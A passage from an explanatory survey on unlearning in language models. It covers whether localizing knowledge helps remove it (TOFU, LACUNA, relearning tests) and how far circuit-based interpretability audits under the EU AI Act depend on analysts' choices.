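In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided relying on a single stopping point. They ran unlearning on a tenth of TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs until the model had forgotten nearly all of that tenth. They then mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions to get a series of models between the two.

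For each mixture they measured *extraction strength*, which is higher when the model has to be given less of an answer before it can complete the rest. A model that can finish a ten-word answer after two words has an extraction strength of about 0.8. They then plotted retention against forgetting. The area under this curve is larger if the model retains more at each level of forgetting. Their second measure was TOFU's forget quality at the point where the model still had 95% of its original utility. Higher scores are better, and the untreated models score −20 to −21.

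They chose among parameters called *value vectors*. Each neuron in an MLP block has one, which it scales by its activation and adds to the block's output. Each localization method selected the top 10% of these vectors, and the team then used NPO to train only those. "Activations" is a simple method that favours vectors with strong activations.

| Region | Llama 3.1 8B: area | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | OLMo2 7B: area | OLMo2 7B: forget quality |
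|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random regions came first on both measures in both models. In Llama, the gap in area between random regions and WAGLE is smaller than the variation between the three random regions tested (a standard deviation of 0.005), so it is best read as a tie. In OLMo2, random regions lead the next-best method by 0.040, which is far larger than that variation.

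WAGLE might have done worse than random regions because the team adapted it to value vectors, whereas the original scores single weights. So they repeated the test with the original procedure, which trains the top 80% of weights, and random weights again did slightly better. Training 80% of the weights is a weak test of location, though, because any two sets of that size share at least three-quarters of their weights. WAGLE got a slightly larger area than random regions in two other variations, one with only 5% of the vectors and one with RMU, but its forget quality was worse in both.

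### Planting knowledge in a known place

These methods could have failed because they looked in the wrong place. To remove that possibility, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would be:

1. They fine-tuned the model on the retain set, changing all its parameters.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
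3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by training the planted vectors and once by training a different random 10%.

They did this with four objectives, including WGA, a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to words the model is confident about. The areas under the curves, averaged over five random seeds, were:

| Objective | Llama: planted region | Llama: random region | OLMo2: planted region | OLMo2: random region |
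|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the exact location of the knowledge gave no clear benefit. No difference was statistically significant on either measure (all p > 0.3). A smaller experiment with invented personal records gave a similar result.

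A p-value above 0.3 does not show that the two regions are equally good, because a few noisy runs can miss a real difference. With WGA on Llama, the planted region was ahead by 0.007, and scores varied by about 0.02 from seed to seed. If we treat the runs as independent, a rough 95% interval for the true difference is −0.02 to +0.03. An advantage of 0.03 would be several times the gap between random regions and WAGLE in the same model. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then run enough seeds for the whole interval to fall within that limit. Still, the planted region came first in only 9 of the 16 comparisons across both measures, so a large and consistent advantage seems unlikely.

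### Suppressing an answer and erasing its source

In the random condition, training could not change the planted vectors, so they remain intact in the model even though it appears to have forgotten the authors. Resetting the random region to its earlier values would restore all the knowledge.

Suppose a planted vector adds 4 to the logit of the correct next digit of a phone number. Unlearning can reduce that contribution to 0, or leave it alone and train another vector to subtract 4. The outputs are identical, but the second change suppresses the answer without erasing the knowledge. Training the region that contains the planted vector does not guarantee erasure, since the vector that subtracts 4 could be in that region too.

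Looking at activations may not reveal the difference. Lee and colleagues also trained each region to make every MLP block's output match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. The random region could match those outputs about as well as the planted one. So training a random region can make even the model's internal activity look like that of a model that never learned the material, at least on the inputs used for the comparison.

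Other researchers had already suspected that unlearning often only suppresses knowledge. Lee and colleagues cite *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), which found that current methods change how a model retrieves knowledge but leave the value vectors that store it largely unchanged. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong and colleagues found that unlearned models retain knowledge an attacker could exploit. They also tried to unlearn by targeting the MLP blocks that contain this knowledge, but the only approaches that removed it relied on information a real engineer would not have.

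A relearning test is another way to check for suppression. The tester trains the unlearned model a little more, on material that neither contains nor implies the facts in question, and then asks it about those facts. If unlearning left the facts stored in the model and only suppressed them, the extra training may weaken the suppression and bring back the old answers. The answers should not return if unlearning removed the stored facts. Material that implies the facts would spoil the test, because the model could learn them again from it.

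### Personal data in scattered weights

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) combined planted knowledge with a relearning test. The researchers continued pretraining two OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people. They split the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a profile could change only its group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The forget set consisted of three groups, so 15% of the eligible weights held the knowledge to remove.

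They measured *localization precision* by scoring how much, or in what direction, unlearning changed each weight. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each method got the benefit of whichever scoring rule suited it best. For email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | Precision | Tokens of forgotten addresses still correct |
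|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (a successor of ROME) | 0.500 | 63% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 37% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 18% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 2% |

The oracle is GradDiff allowed to change only the weights that hold the forget set, so its precision is high by construction. The other methods score low partly because of the experiment's design. The planted weights are scattered at random, so nearly every module contains about the same share of them, and a method that selects whole modules cannot pick them out. But precision was no better within the modules that MemFlex and AlphaEdit edited.

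The oracle also preserved more of the model's general knowledge. In the larger model, SimNPO cut the share of correct tokens in email addresses to 10%, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 29 percentage points. The oracle cut the share to 2%, and the MMLU score fell by 1.5 points.

For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models on other people's personal data and counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once. Many email addresses came back after unlearning with MemFlex or AlphaEdit, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. They conclude that precise unlearning is more robust.

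The results for numbers fit this conclusion less well. SimNPO resisted relearning as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, although its precision was barely above chance. In the larger model, no phone numbers leaked after MemFlex either, and the team doesn't explain why. Leakage was generally lower in the larger model, which the team says could mean that the test was too weak at that size. If so, a tie between two methods in that model is weak evidence that either erased anything.

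A more basic problem is that we can't tell how much of the oracle's advantage over SimNPO comes from where it changes weights. The two methods also differ in how many weights they may change and in their objectives. Changing fewer weights might protect the model's general abilities wherever those weights are, and GradDiff, the oracle's objective, might behave differently from SimNPO under relearning. Boglioni and colleagues did not run GradDiff on a random 15% of the other weights, which would have helped isolate the effect of location.

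### Why the two experiments disagree

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the right region, and Boglioni and colleagues found a large one. The experiments are compatible, because they asked different questions:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in | 10% of MLP value vectors | 15% of eligible weights, scattered individually |
| Retained knowledge | May use the planted vectors too | Retained profiles planted in separate weights |
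| Compared with | A random region of equal size | Other unlearning methods |
| Objective | The same in both regions | Different for each method |
| Tested | Outputs | Outputs, and leakage after relearning |

The last row probably matters most. A counterweight in a random region can produce the same outputs as erasure, so output tests should find little difference between them, but the counterweight may be easier to undo. Both results would then be right, and location would affect how long the forgetting lasts more than how good it looks at first.

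The second row may explain why the oracle also looked better before relearning. Lee and colleagues first trained all parameters on the retain set, so the vectors they later planted could already hold some of the retained knowledge, and changing those vectors could damage that knowledge. In LACUNA, the oracle could not change any weight assigned to a retained profile.

An experiment would settle whether changing the right parameters matters if it applied the same objective to the planted weights and to several random sets of the same size, tuned each equally well, and compared leakage after relearning. Lee and colleagues ran the random-set control and Boglioni and colleagues ran the relearning test, but neither study did both.

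In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of choosing value vectors, including random choice, with the same number of parameters each time. They scored each method by the gain in forgetting minus the damage to everything else. On questions derived from TOFU, random choice ranked third of the ten with both NPO and SimNPO, and WAGLE ranked last. On LACUNA's 7-billion-parameter model, random choice ranked ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO. The success of random regions in the study by Lee and colleagues may therefore be partly specific to TOFU.

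This doesn't show that the better methods found LACUNA's planted weights. In most layers, about 15% of the weights in any value vector are forget-set weights, so no choice of vectors could match the planted pattern. The better methods must have gained in some other way, perhaps by choosing vectors that strongly affect the personal data but have little effect on other things. Qian and colleagues also did not test relearning on these models.

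Their main experiment also distinguishes where a fact is stored from where it is best to intervene. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices. A storage score identified where a fact was stored almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981 (0.5 is chance). But unlearning worked better through the adapter for 35 of 36 facts, and the place that stored a fact was the better one to change for only 17 of the 36.

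The figure of 17 mostly reflects the experiment's design rather than how reliable a guide storage is. If half of the facts were stored in each place, as the matched pairs suggest, and unlearning through the adapter almost always works better, then the storage location will match the better choice about half the time. The experiment found that one place was easier to unlearn through, regardless of which facts it stored. Like the study by Lee and colleagues, it concerns how well a model forgets without damage, and it does not show whether the forgetting lasts.

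### Facts the model learned by itself

Knowledge planted in a known location may not behave like knowledge from ordinary training. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) instead worked with facts that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B had learned in pretraining, such as which sport an athlete plays.

Recall of an athlete's sport can be divided into two stages. In the first, fact lookup, MLP layers add "basketball" to the model's representation of a basketball player's name. In the second, extraction, later components move that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure effects on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to select extraction components. If an engineer changes only those, the sport is still present in the middle of the network, and a differently worded question may reach it by another route.

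Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training a linear probe at each layer to read an athlete's sport from the activations, then choosing the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They compared fine-tuning the lookup layers with fine-tuning components selected by causal tracing, random components with the same number of parameters, and the whole model.

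When the questions changed so that the models had to pick the sport from a list, models with lookup edits gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited at other sites. After edits at sites chosen by output-based methods, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, while after lookup edits it mostly read the new one.

The relearning results are consistent with this. Guo and colleagues retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so 20% is little or no evidence that the old knowledge survived.

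This is the best evidence so far that location affects how durable a removal is, because it combines ordinary knowledge, one training method, random sites of equal size and a relearning test. But the evidence is narrow, because the relearning comparison relies on one type of fact with three possible answers. In another task, the models had to forget every athlete in one sport, and relearning half of them revealed the answer for the rest. With a more varied set of facts, relearning recovered almost nothing wherever the edit was made, so the test could not distinguish good removals from bad ones.

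The lookup edits also replaced the old sport with a specific wrong one. An unlearning method that only lowers the probability of the right answer doesn't write a new value into those layers, and might leave more of the original knowledge in place.

### Whether planted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge

The results of Guo and colleagues depend on early and late components doing different jobs. Planting knowledge in random weights ignores this difference. LACUNA spreads a person's email address over attention heads and MLP blocks throughout most of the network, with no reason for one stage to hold more of it than another. Lee and colleagues confined the planted knowledge to MLP value vectors, but chose those vectors at random from all layers. Neither experiment can test whether it helps to change the layers where a model normally looks facts up.

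Confining knowledge also makes it harder to learn. Boglioni and colleagues found that neither of their models memorized the profiles well enough to be useful when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. Even with 5%, the models memorized less than when training could change every weight. Ordinary training probably spreads a fact more widely. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories in models trained this way may not be very localized. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to models that learned with all their parameters.

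A planted fact also has a single source by design. An ordinary fact may have several, since it can appear in many contexts during training and the model can learn more than one way to produce it. As with the sufficient sets discussed earlier, erasing one would leave the others. In this respect, planted knowledge is probably easier to remove than ordinary knowledge.

Ordinary facts also share weights with everything else the model knows. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), who also distinguished AND gates from OR gates in circuits, address this in *CLUE*. They find one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, then write both as logical formulas and use a solver to look for a way to break the first circuit and keep the second.

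For example, suppose the forget circuit needs both neurons a and b, and the retain circuit needs both b and c. The engineer has to keep b and c to preserve the retain circuit, so a has to change. If the forget circuit instead works with either a or b alone, both would have to change, but the retain circuit needs b, so b is a *conflict neuron*. CLUE trains neurons like a only to forget, and conflict neurons to both forget and retain.

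In a test on Zephyr-7B, the forget set was knowledge useful for cyberattacks and the retain set was judging the sentiment of a text. About 4% of neurons were needed only for the forget set, and 44% were in conflict. If these figures are roughly right, the model has no separate region of cyberattack knowledge to delete. But circuits from such searches can vary a great deal, so a second search might sort the neurons differently. Also, if the search misses one branch of an OR gate, the solver will treat the forget circuit as broken when it still works.

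CLUE performed better than WAGLE in this test. After CLUE, the model got 73% of the cyberattack questions wrong and kept 91% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 71% and 77% after WAGLE. But CLUE changed about 58% of the parameters and trained in two stages, while WAGLE used one. The main comparison also has no randomly chosen region as a control, so the improvement could come from the training procedure as much as from the choice of neurons. Both methods seriously damaged performance on a set of unrelated tasks, where average accuracy fell from 62% to 39% after CLUE and 38% after WAGLE.

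Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by confining sensitive knowledge to chosen weights during training, as Boglioni and colleagues recommend. If a model has already been trained, they have to search for the weights that hold the knowledge and rely on tests to show that it has been removed.

### Testing a claimed removal

The tests below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so a removal that fails an early one does not need the later ones.

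1. **Write down the claim.** The engineer should list what the model must forget and what it must keep, and decide how much leakage and damage is acceptable. This should include a minimum difference that would count as an advantage for one region over another. "The model no longer gives the number" is a claim about outputs, and step 2 can support it. "The number is no longer in the model" needs the later steps too.

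2. **Ask in other ways.** The forget set needs paraphrases, multiple-choice versions and questions that use the fact indirectly. The edits that Guo and colleagues made outside the lookup layers often failed when the format changed. Retained knowledge needs the same treatment, including facts close to the forgotten ones and unrelated abilities.

3. **Compare regions along the whole trade-off.** As with editing, the engineer should compare the located region with equally well-tuned random regions of the same size. For unlearning, the comparison should use the same objective throughout and equal levels of retained ability. This step also shows whether a simpler method would do.

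4. **Look for the old answer inside.** A probe trained on facts the model still knows can test whether the forgotten ones remain readable, especially in the layers before the change. A positive result shows that information is left. A negative one is weaker, because a counterweight can hide the knowledge from a probe too. If an experiment has planted the knowledge, the engineer can also check directly whether the planted weights went back towards their earlier values.

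5. **Try to make the knowledge return.** The relearning material must not contain or imply the tested facts. Two comparisons make the result readable. A model that never knew the facts shows how many right answers come from guessing, and a model that only suppresses them shows whether the test can bring anything back. If nothing returns in the second model, the test is too weak to support a claim of erasure. The number of facts matters as well. If none of 100 independent facts leaks, the true leakage rate could still be about 3%.

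6. **Search again after any failure.** Returning knowledge may come from the original source, which the change only suppressed, or from a second source that the first search missed. The engineer can rerun the localization on the unlearned model to look for a backup. Any further change means repeating steps 2 to 5, because it can undo the earlier removal or damage something that had survived it.

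## Auditing a model when analysts can reach different explanations

An engineer who removes knowledge from a model can test the removal by trying to bring the knowledge back. An auditor who explains how a model works can't use that test, because the auditor changes nothing in the model. One basic check is to give the model to a second competent auditor and compare the conclusions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Pravin Mahale treats two auditors reaching the same conclusion as the definition of an audit.

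It is probably enough for two auditors' conclusions to be compatible. If one auditor reports that the late layers contribute most to the behavior and another names three attention heads in those layers, the second report only adds detail. If the second auditor names the early layers instead, a regulator who sees only one report can't know that the other was possible. Agreement doesn't show that either auditor is right, because both can make the same mistake with the same flawed tool, but a conclusion that changes with the auditor is weak evidence about the model.

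### What the EU AI Act requires

Mahale's study concerns evidence that companies might submit under the EU AI Act. The Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, who uses it. The table summarizes the relevant parts of the European Commission's *Annex IV*, *Article 14* and *Article 86* pages.

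| Provision | Who must act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | Provider | Document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and the key design choices with the reasons for them |
| Annex IV, points 2(e) and 3 | Provider | Document the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Provider | Supply the system in a form that lets human overseers interpret its output correctly |
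| Article 86(1) | Deployer | Give a person whom a decision seriously affects "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

The Act does not require circuit analysis, and none of these provisions mentions circuits, neurons or attention heads. Point 2(b) refers to "the relevance of the different parameters", but this needn't mean the individual weights of a network. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic by stating what information it takes in, what it learned to predict, and how its score leads to a decision. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for such documentation, but this is more a prediction about what companies will file than a reading of the law.

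Circuits seem even less suited to Article 86. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, says that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A rejected applicant can dispute a wrong entry in their payment history, but learning that the model's early layers determined the outcome does little to help them challenge it.

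Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Annex IV and Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the previous dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amendment did not change the wording of the provisions in the table, but it lets smaller companies supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

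It is less clear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on its wording the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### Running 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

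Mahale tested how much a circuit-based statement about GPT-2 small's behaviour on the IOI task depends on the analyst. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, took each option from a published implementation, and ran the combinations. The last column below gives the flip rate that remains when analysts agree on that row's choice but differ on the others.

| Choice | Options | Remaining flip rate |
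|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 0.594 |
| Ablation method | 7 | 0.701 |
| Discovery objective (the quantity used to score edges) | 7, of which 6 ran | 0.702 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 | 0.707 |
| Type of corrupted input | 4 | 0.709 |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 0.723 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 0.731 |

Five of the seven ablation methods use corrupted inputs, with four types of corruption to choose from, and two do not, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. With six objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds, this makes 1,320 searches. Combining each search with four metrics and three thresholds gives 15,840 specifications. Mahale planned 18,480, but a seventh objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library. He left the error in place because the library was part of what the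 study was testing.

A fixed program that used no language model turned each circuit into a short statement for a human overseer. The statement gave the circuit's dominant band of layers (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Before running the main experiment, Mahale published the analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

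Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. They divided as follows:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The flip rate was 0.732, so two specifications picked at random led to different statements almost three times out of four. The most common statement (modal share 0.411) attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late layers.

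Some of these flips are harmless, since "late and sparse" and "late and moderate" give the same location. But when Mahale reduced the statement to the layer band alone, the flip rate was still 0.573. Changing the boundaries between the size classes made little difference, with flip rates between 0.70 and 0.77 when Mahale halved them, doubled them or used several other divisions.

No single choice accounts for the disagreement. The metric matters most, but fixing it lowers the flip rate only to 0.594. A standards body could try fixing several choices together, which might work better because the combination of ablation method and corrupted input explained 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) in the study, and size has a large effect on the statement. Fixing every choice would bring the flip rate to zero, but only because all auditors would then run the same analysis,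 whether or not it was a good one.

### A rule for filing evidence

Mahale proposes a rule that regulators could apply without deciding which analysis is correct. A company would list the specifications that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then run the specifications. If π* is the modal share and α is the tolerance, the company may file the evidence only if

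π* ≥ 1 − α

Mahale's tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% require at least 95%, 90% and 80% of the specifications to give the same statement. The measured modal share was 0.411, which fails all three. More and less detailed versions of the statement failed too. The closest, with a modal share of 0.729, was a version for people affected by a decision. It covered only which part of the input mattered most and had two possible answers.

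The looser tolerances allow more disagreement than they seem to. If 80% of specifications produce the same statement, two specifications picked at random agree between 64% and 68% of the time, depending on how the other 20% are split. A filing could pass at a tolerance of 20% even though a second analyst would contradict it about a third of the time. At 5%, two specifications agree about 90% of the time, which is closer to what people expect from an audit.

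As written, the rule also requires only that some statement be common enough, even if the company filed a different one. Using the share of the filed statement would easily fix this. Deciding how to count failed searches is harder. Mahale calculates the modal share from the 7,561 specifications that produced a statement. If the other 8,279 counted as "no conclusion", the share of the most common statement would fall from 41% to 20%. Neither figure is wrong, but excluding failed searches means a company could improve its result by including methods that return nothing when they would otherwise disagree.

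Companies could also pass with an uninformative statement such as "The model uses several attention heads," which would probably get a modal share of 1. The rule therefore also needs to require that the statement could have been false. One way to check this is to run the same analyses on a model with random weights.

### How much of the disagreement is about the model

Mahale's result is good evidence that the choice of analysis can determine the statement. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has many equally faithful explanations, because the study did not require all the circuits to perform the task well.

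The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Accuracy was about 0.51 at the smallest sizes and rose to about 0.95 at the largest. The task is a choice between two names, so guessing would score 0.50. A third of the circuits that produced a statement had 10 edges, and a competent auditor who tested one of these on its own would not accept it as an explanation of how the model succeeds.

The metrics help explain why such poor circuits got through. *Comprehensiveness* usually measures how much performance falls when an analyst removes the circuit from the full model, so analysts use it to look for a removal set. They use *sufficiency*, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, to look for a sufficient set. The experiments with the three-edge core showed that cutting two edges can break the IOI behaviour, so a small circuit can score well on comprehensiveness without being able to do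 the task. The threshold rule rejected 0.3% of specifications that used comprehensiveness and 78% of those that used sufficiency, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the final statements instead of the planned 25%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from comparing circuits chosen by these different criteria.

#### The effect of circuit size

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges produced the same statement, almost certainly "early and distributed". If so, these circuits make up 87% of the cases behind the most common statement. Judging by the counts, most "sparse" circuits probably had only 10 or 20 edges. Comparing the two most common statements therefore mainly means comparing circuits that contain a large part of the model with circuits that contain almost none of it. Although the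 statements contradict each other, the small circuit could lie entirely inside the large one. These size differences probably also help explain why the median Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits was only 4%.

When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell from 0.732 to 0.275. Also reducing the statement to the layer band brought it to 0.271. Both rates exceed the 0.20 threshold that Mahale set in advance. The 0.275 figure averages two very different groups. Circuits with at least 5,000 edges never produced different statements, perhaps because they touched nearly every component. Even random selections of 1,000 or more edges produced only one statement. Among circuits of equal size below 5,000 edges, Mahale's figures imply a flip rate of about 0.45.

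The comparison with random circuits shows that figures combined across sizes can be misleading. Over all sizes, real circuits had a higher flip rate than random circuits of matching sizes (0.732 against 0.677), which would suggest that the search did worse than chance. At equal sizes, however, real circuits had the lower rate (0.275 against 0.423). The searches therefore find some information about the model, but not enough to determine the layer band.

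#### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation, so the statements might differ even though the circuits work alike. Mahale addresses this possibility with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, which was 0.015 overall and at most 0.047 at any size. The sentences one circuit got wrong therefore had little relation to those another got wrong.

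This answer is weaker than it looks. If two circuits are right about half the time by luck, their successes should be unrelated, so a kappa near zero shows only that neither does the task. For circuits with 95% accuracy, kappa depends heavily on a few mistakes. Kappa is more informative for the circuit sizes in between, and it was low there too, so the circuits are probably not interchangeable. But circuits that often fail may be different fragments of the same mechanism.

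Mahale also finds that the statements differ more often than the circuits' behaviour does. In 40% of cases, one circuit got a sentence right and the other got it wrong, whereas the flip rate for the statements was 73%. Mahale reports that this gap mostly disappeared when the circuits were the same size, and that it reversed at five of the ten sizes.

A study measuring disagreement among equally good explanations would have to apply the same accuracy requirement to every circuit and test a statement that could still be true of some passing circuits and false of others. It would also need to cover other models and tasks. Mahale had planned a replication in Pythia-160M, with 924 searches and success criteria fixed in advance, but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026. No results seem to have appeared since. Larger models have more components for a circuit to use, and Mahale considers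 it unclear whether this would raise or lower the flip rate.

### Conflicts between published explanations

Contradictory explanations have also passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of how neural networks learn group operations, a form of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues published one explanation in 2023, and Stander and colleagues published a conflicting one in 2024. In 2025 a third team concluded that both were partly right, but that the results couldn't be compared directly because the studies used different methods. A regulator who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no warning of the conflict.

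Lan and colleagues' proposal would try to resolve such conflicts, unlike Mahale's rule. They want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper, and these gradually turn into auditing guidelines. Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted an assumption, everyone following a claim that depends on it would get a warning.

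Under current guidelines, auditors should check whether researchers tested a random or complete set of cases instead of a favourable selection, whether they reported failures, and whether the method gives a worse result on a random model, as it should. For activation patching, auditors should also check whether the outcome changes with the choice of corrupted prompts. These checks would have caught some of the problems described in earlier sections, such as masks that select working networks from random weights.

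One objection is that practical success is enough evidence, so if a steering vector makes a model behave better, perhaps nobody needs to audit the explanation behind it. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "better" and check that the tests resemble real use. The reply is fair, but it supports testing outcomes at least as much as auditing explanations. Another objection is that the field is too young for fixed standards. Lan and colleagues agree that guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

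The platform does not exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on people using it. They also say that exhaustive checks could require too many resources on the most capable models. Mahale's rule has a similar difficulty. Running 1,320 searches is feasible in GPT-2 small, but an auditor of a much larger model would probably have to sample the specifications, and someone would have to decide how.

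### Picking the convenient explanation

So far the analysts have been honest, but a company that wants a particular conclusion can run several analyses and submit only the one it likes. This problem is well known in psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued in 2011 that undisclosed choices in collecting and analysing data let researchers present almost anything as statistically significant. Mahale's design comes from later work in the same field, which recommends reporting the results of all defensible analyses together.

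Mahale's percentages show how easy this would be for circuits. If an analyst tries five random specifications that each produce a statement, there is an 81% chance that at least one statement is "late and sparse" and a 93% chance that at least one is "early and distributed". The analyst has about a 74% chance of getting both and being able to choose between them. Either report would accurately describe its analysis and cite published methods, so a reader who saw only that report could not tell that the analyst had selected it.

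Checking the filed circuit's score may not expose the selection either. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that people can inflate sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanation. Mahale's filing rule requires a company to declare its specifications, but a company that has already run many could declare only the ones that agree. The best protection is to fix the specifications in a dated plan before seeing any results, and to have someone other than the company choose at least some of them.

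### Choosing among equally accurate models

A company can also choose between models. In the lending example, models A and B both reject an applicant who has a missed payment and an overdrawn account. The lender will give the applicant the missed payment as the reason if it uses A and the overdraft if it uses B. In 2022 Brunet and colleagues found that risk-assessment models with similar overall performance could give contradictory explanations of the same case.

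*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites Black and colleagues' point that US laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act try to make credit decisions less arbitrary, partly by requiring lenders to justify them. But an explanation can be completely accurate about model A and still omit that the lender could have used model B, a choice that decides the outcome for an applicant with only a missed payment.

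Having several good models can also help applicants. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) summarizes an argument by Black and colleagues that developers can choose a fairer or more interpretable model from among them without losing accuracy. Suppose 40 new applicants from one ethnic group each have exactly one of the two problems, 30 with a missed payment and 10 with an overdraft. Model A would reject 30 of them and model B only 10. If A and B are equally accurate, the lender can avoid 20 rejections in this group by choosing B. The lender would need to check the models' accuracy on such applicants, because the old records include no borrowers with only one problem.

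A lender that picks at random among equally accurate models may miss a fairer one. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, developed methods for sampling equally accurate models and finding the fairest by standard measures. But a model that is better for a group can still be worse for some of its members. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* cites work by Sokol and colleagues on how hard it is to give every individual their most favourable outcome.

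It may also be better for companies to use different models. If every employer has its own somewhat arbitrary criteria, an applicant rejected by one may succeed with another. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* notes that applicants can lose this protection when every employer uses the same model.

None of these benefits carries over to choosing between explanations of one fixed model. Switching from model A to model B changes who gets a loan, whereas switching from an "early layers" explanation to a "late layers" one changes only what the company tells people about its decisions. The argument for using multiplicity to increase fairness is therefore not a reason for companies to pick the most favourable explanation of a model they already use.

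Developers who can choose among equally accurate models could pick a fairer or a less fair one, and Black and colleagues argue that they should have to justify their choice. The EU rules may already require something similar. Annex IV covers key design choices, their rationale and any trade-offs, so a provider that chose one of several equally accurate models could reasonably have to explain why.

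### What an audit report should disclose

An audit report that relies on a circuit should let a reader see how easily it could have reached another conclusion. It should include:

- the exact claim, and a result that would have shown it to be false;
- the test the circuit passed, its score on new data, and whether the test was for a sufficient set or a removal set;
- every specification the analysts ran, including those that crashed or returned nothing, and whether they chose the list before seeing results;
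- the share of specifications that support the filed claim, the flip rate, and both figures again for circuits of similar size and accuracy;
- the most common rival claim and its share;
- the results of the same analysis on random circuits of equal size and on a model with random weights;
- any equally accurate models that the provider considered, how their decisions differed between groups, and why it chose this one.

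The rival claim may be the most useful item for readers without technical training, because "41% of analyses point to the early layers and 28% to a few components in the late layers" is easier to understand than a flip rate of 0.732.

### Conclusions that do not depend on location

Some findings remain valid even if auditors never agree on where a behaviour comes from.

| Conclusion | Does it survive disagreement about location? |
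|---|---|
| The system makes more errors for one group than for another | Yes, because auditors measure it from the outputs |
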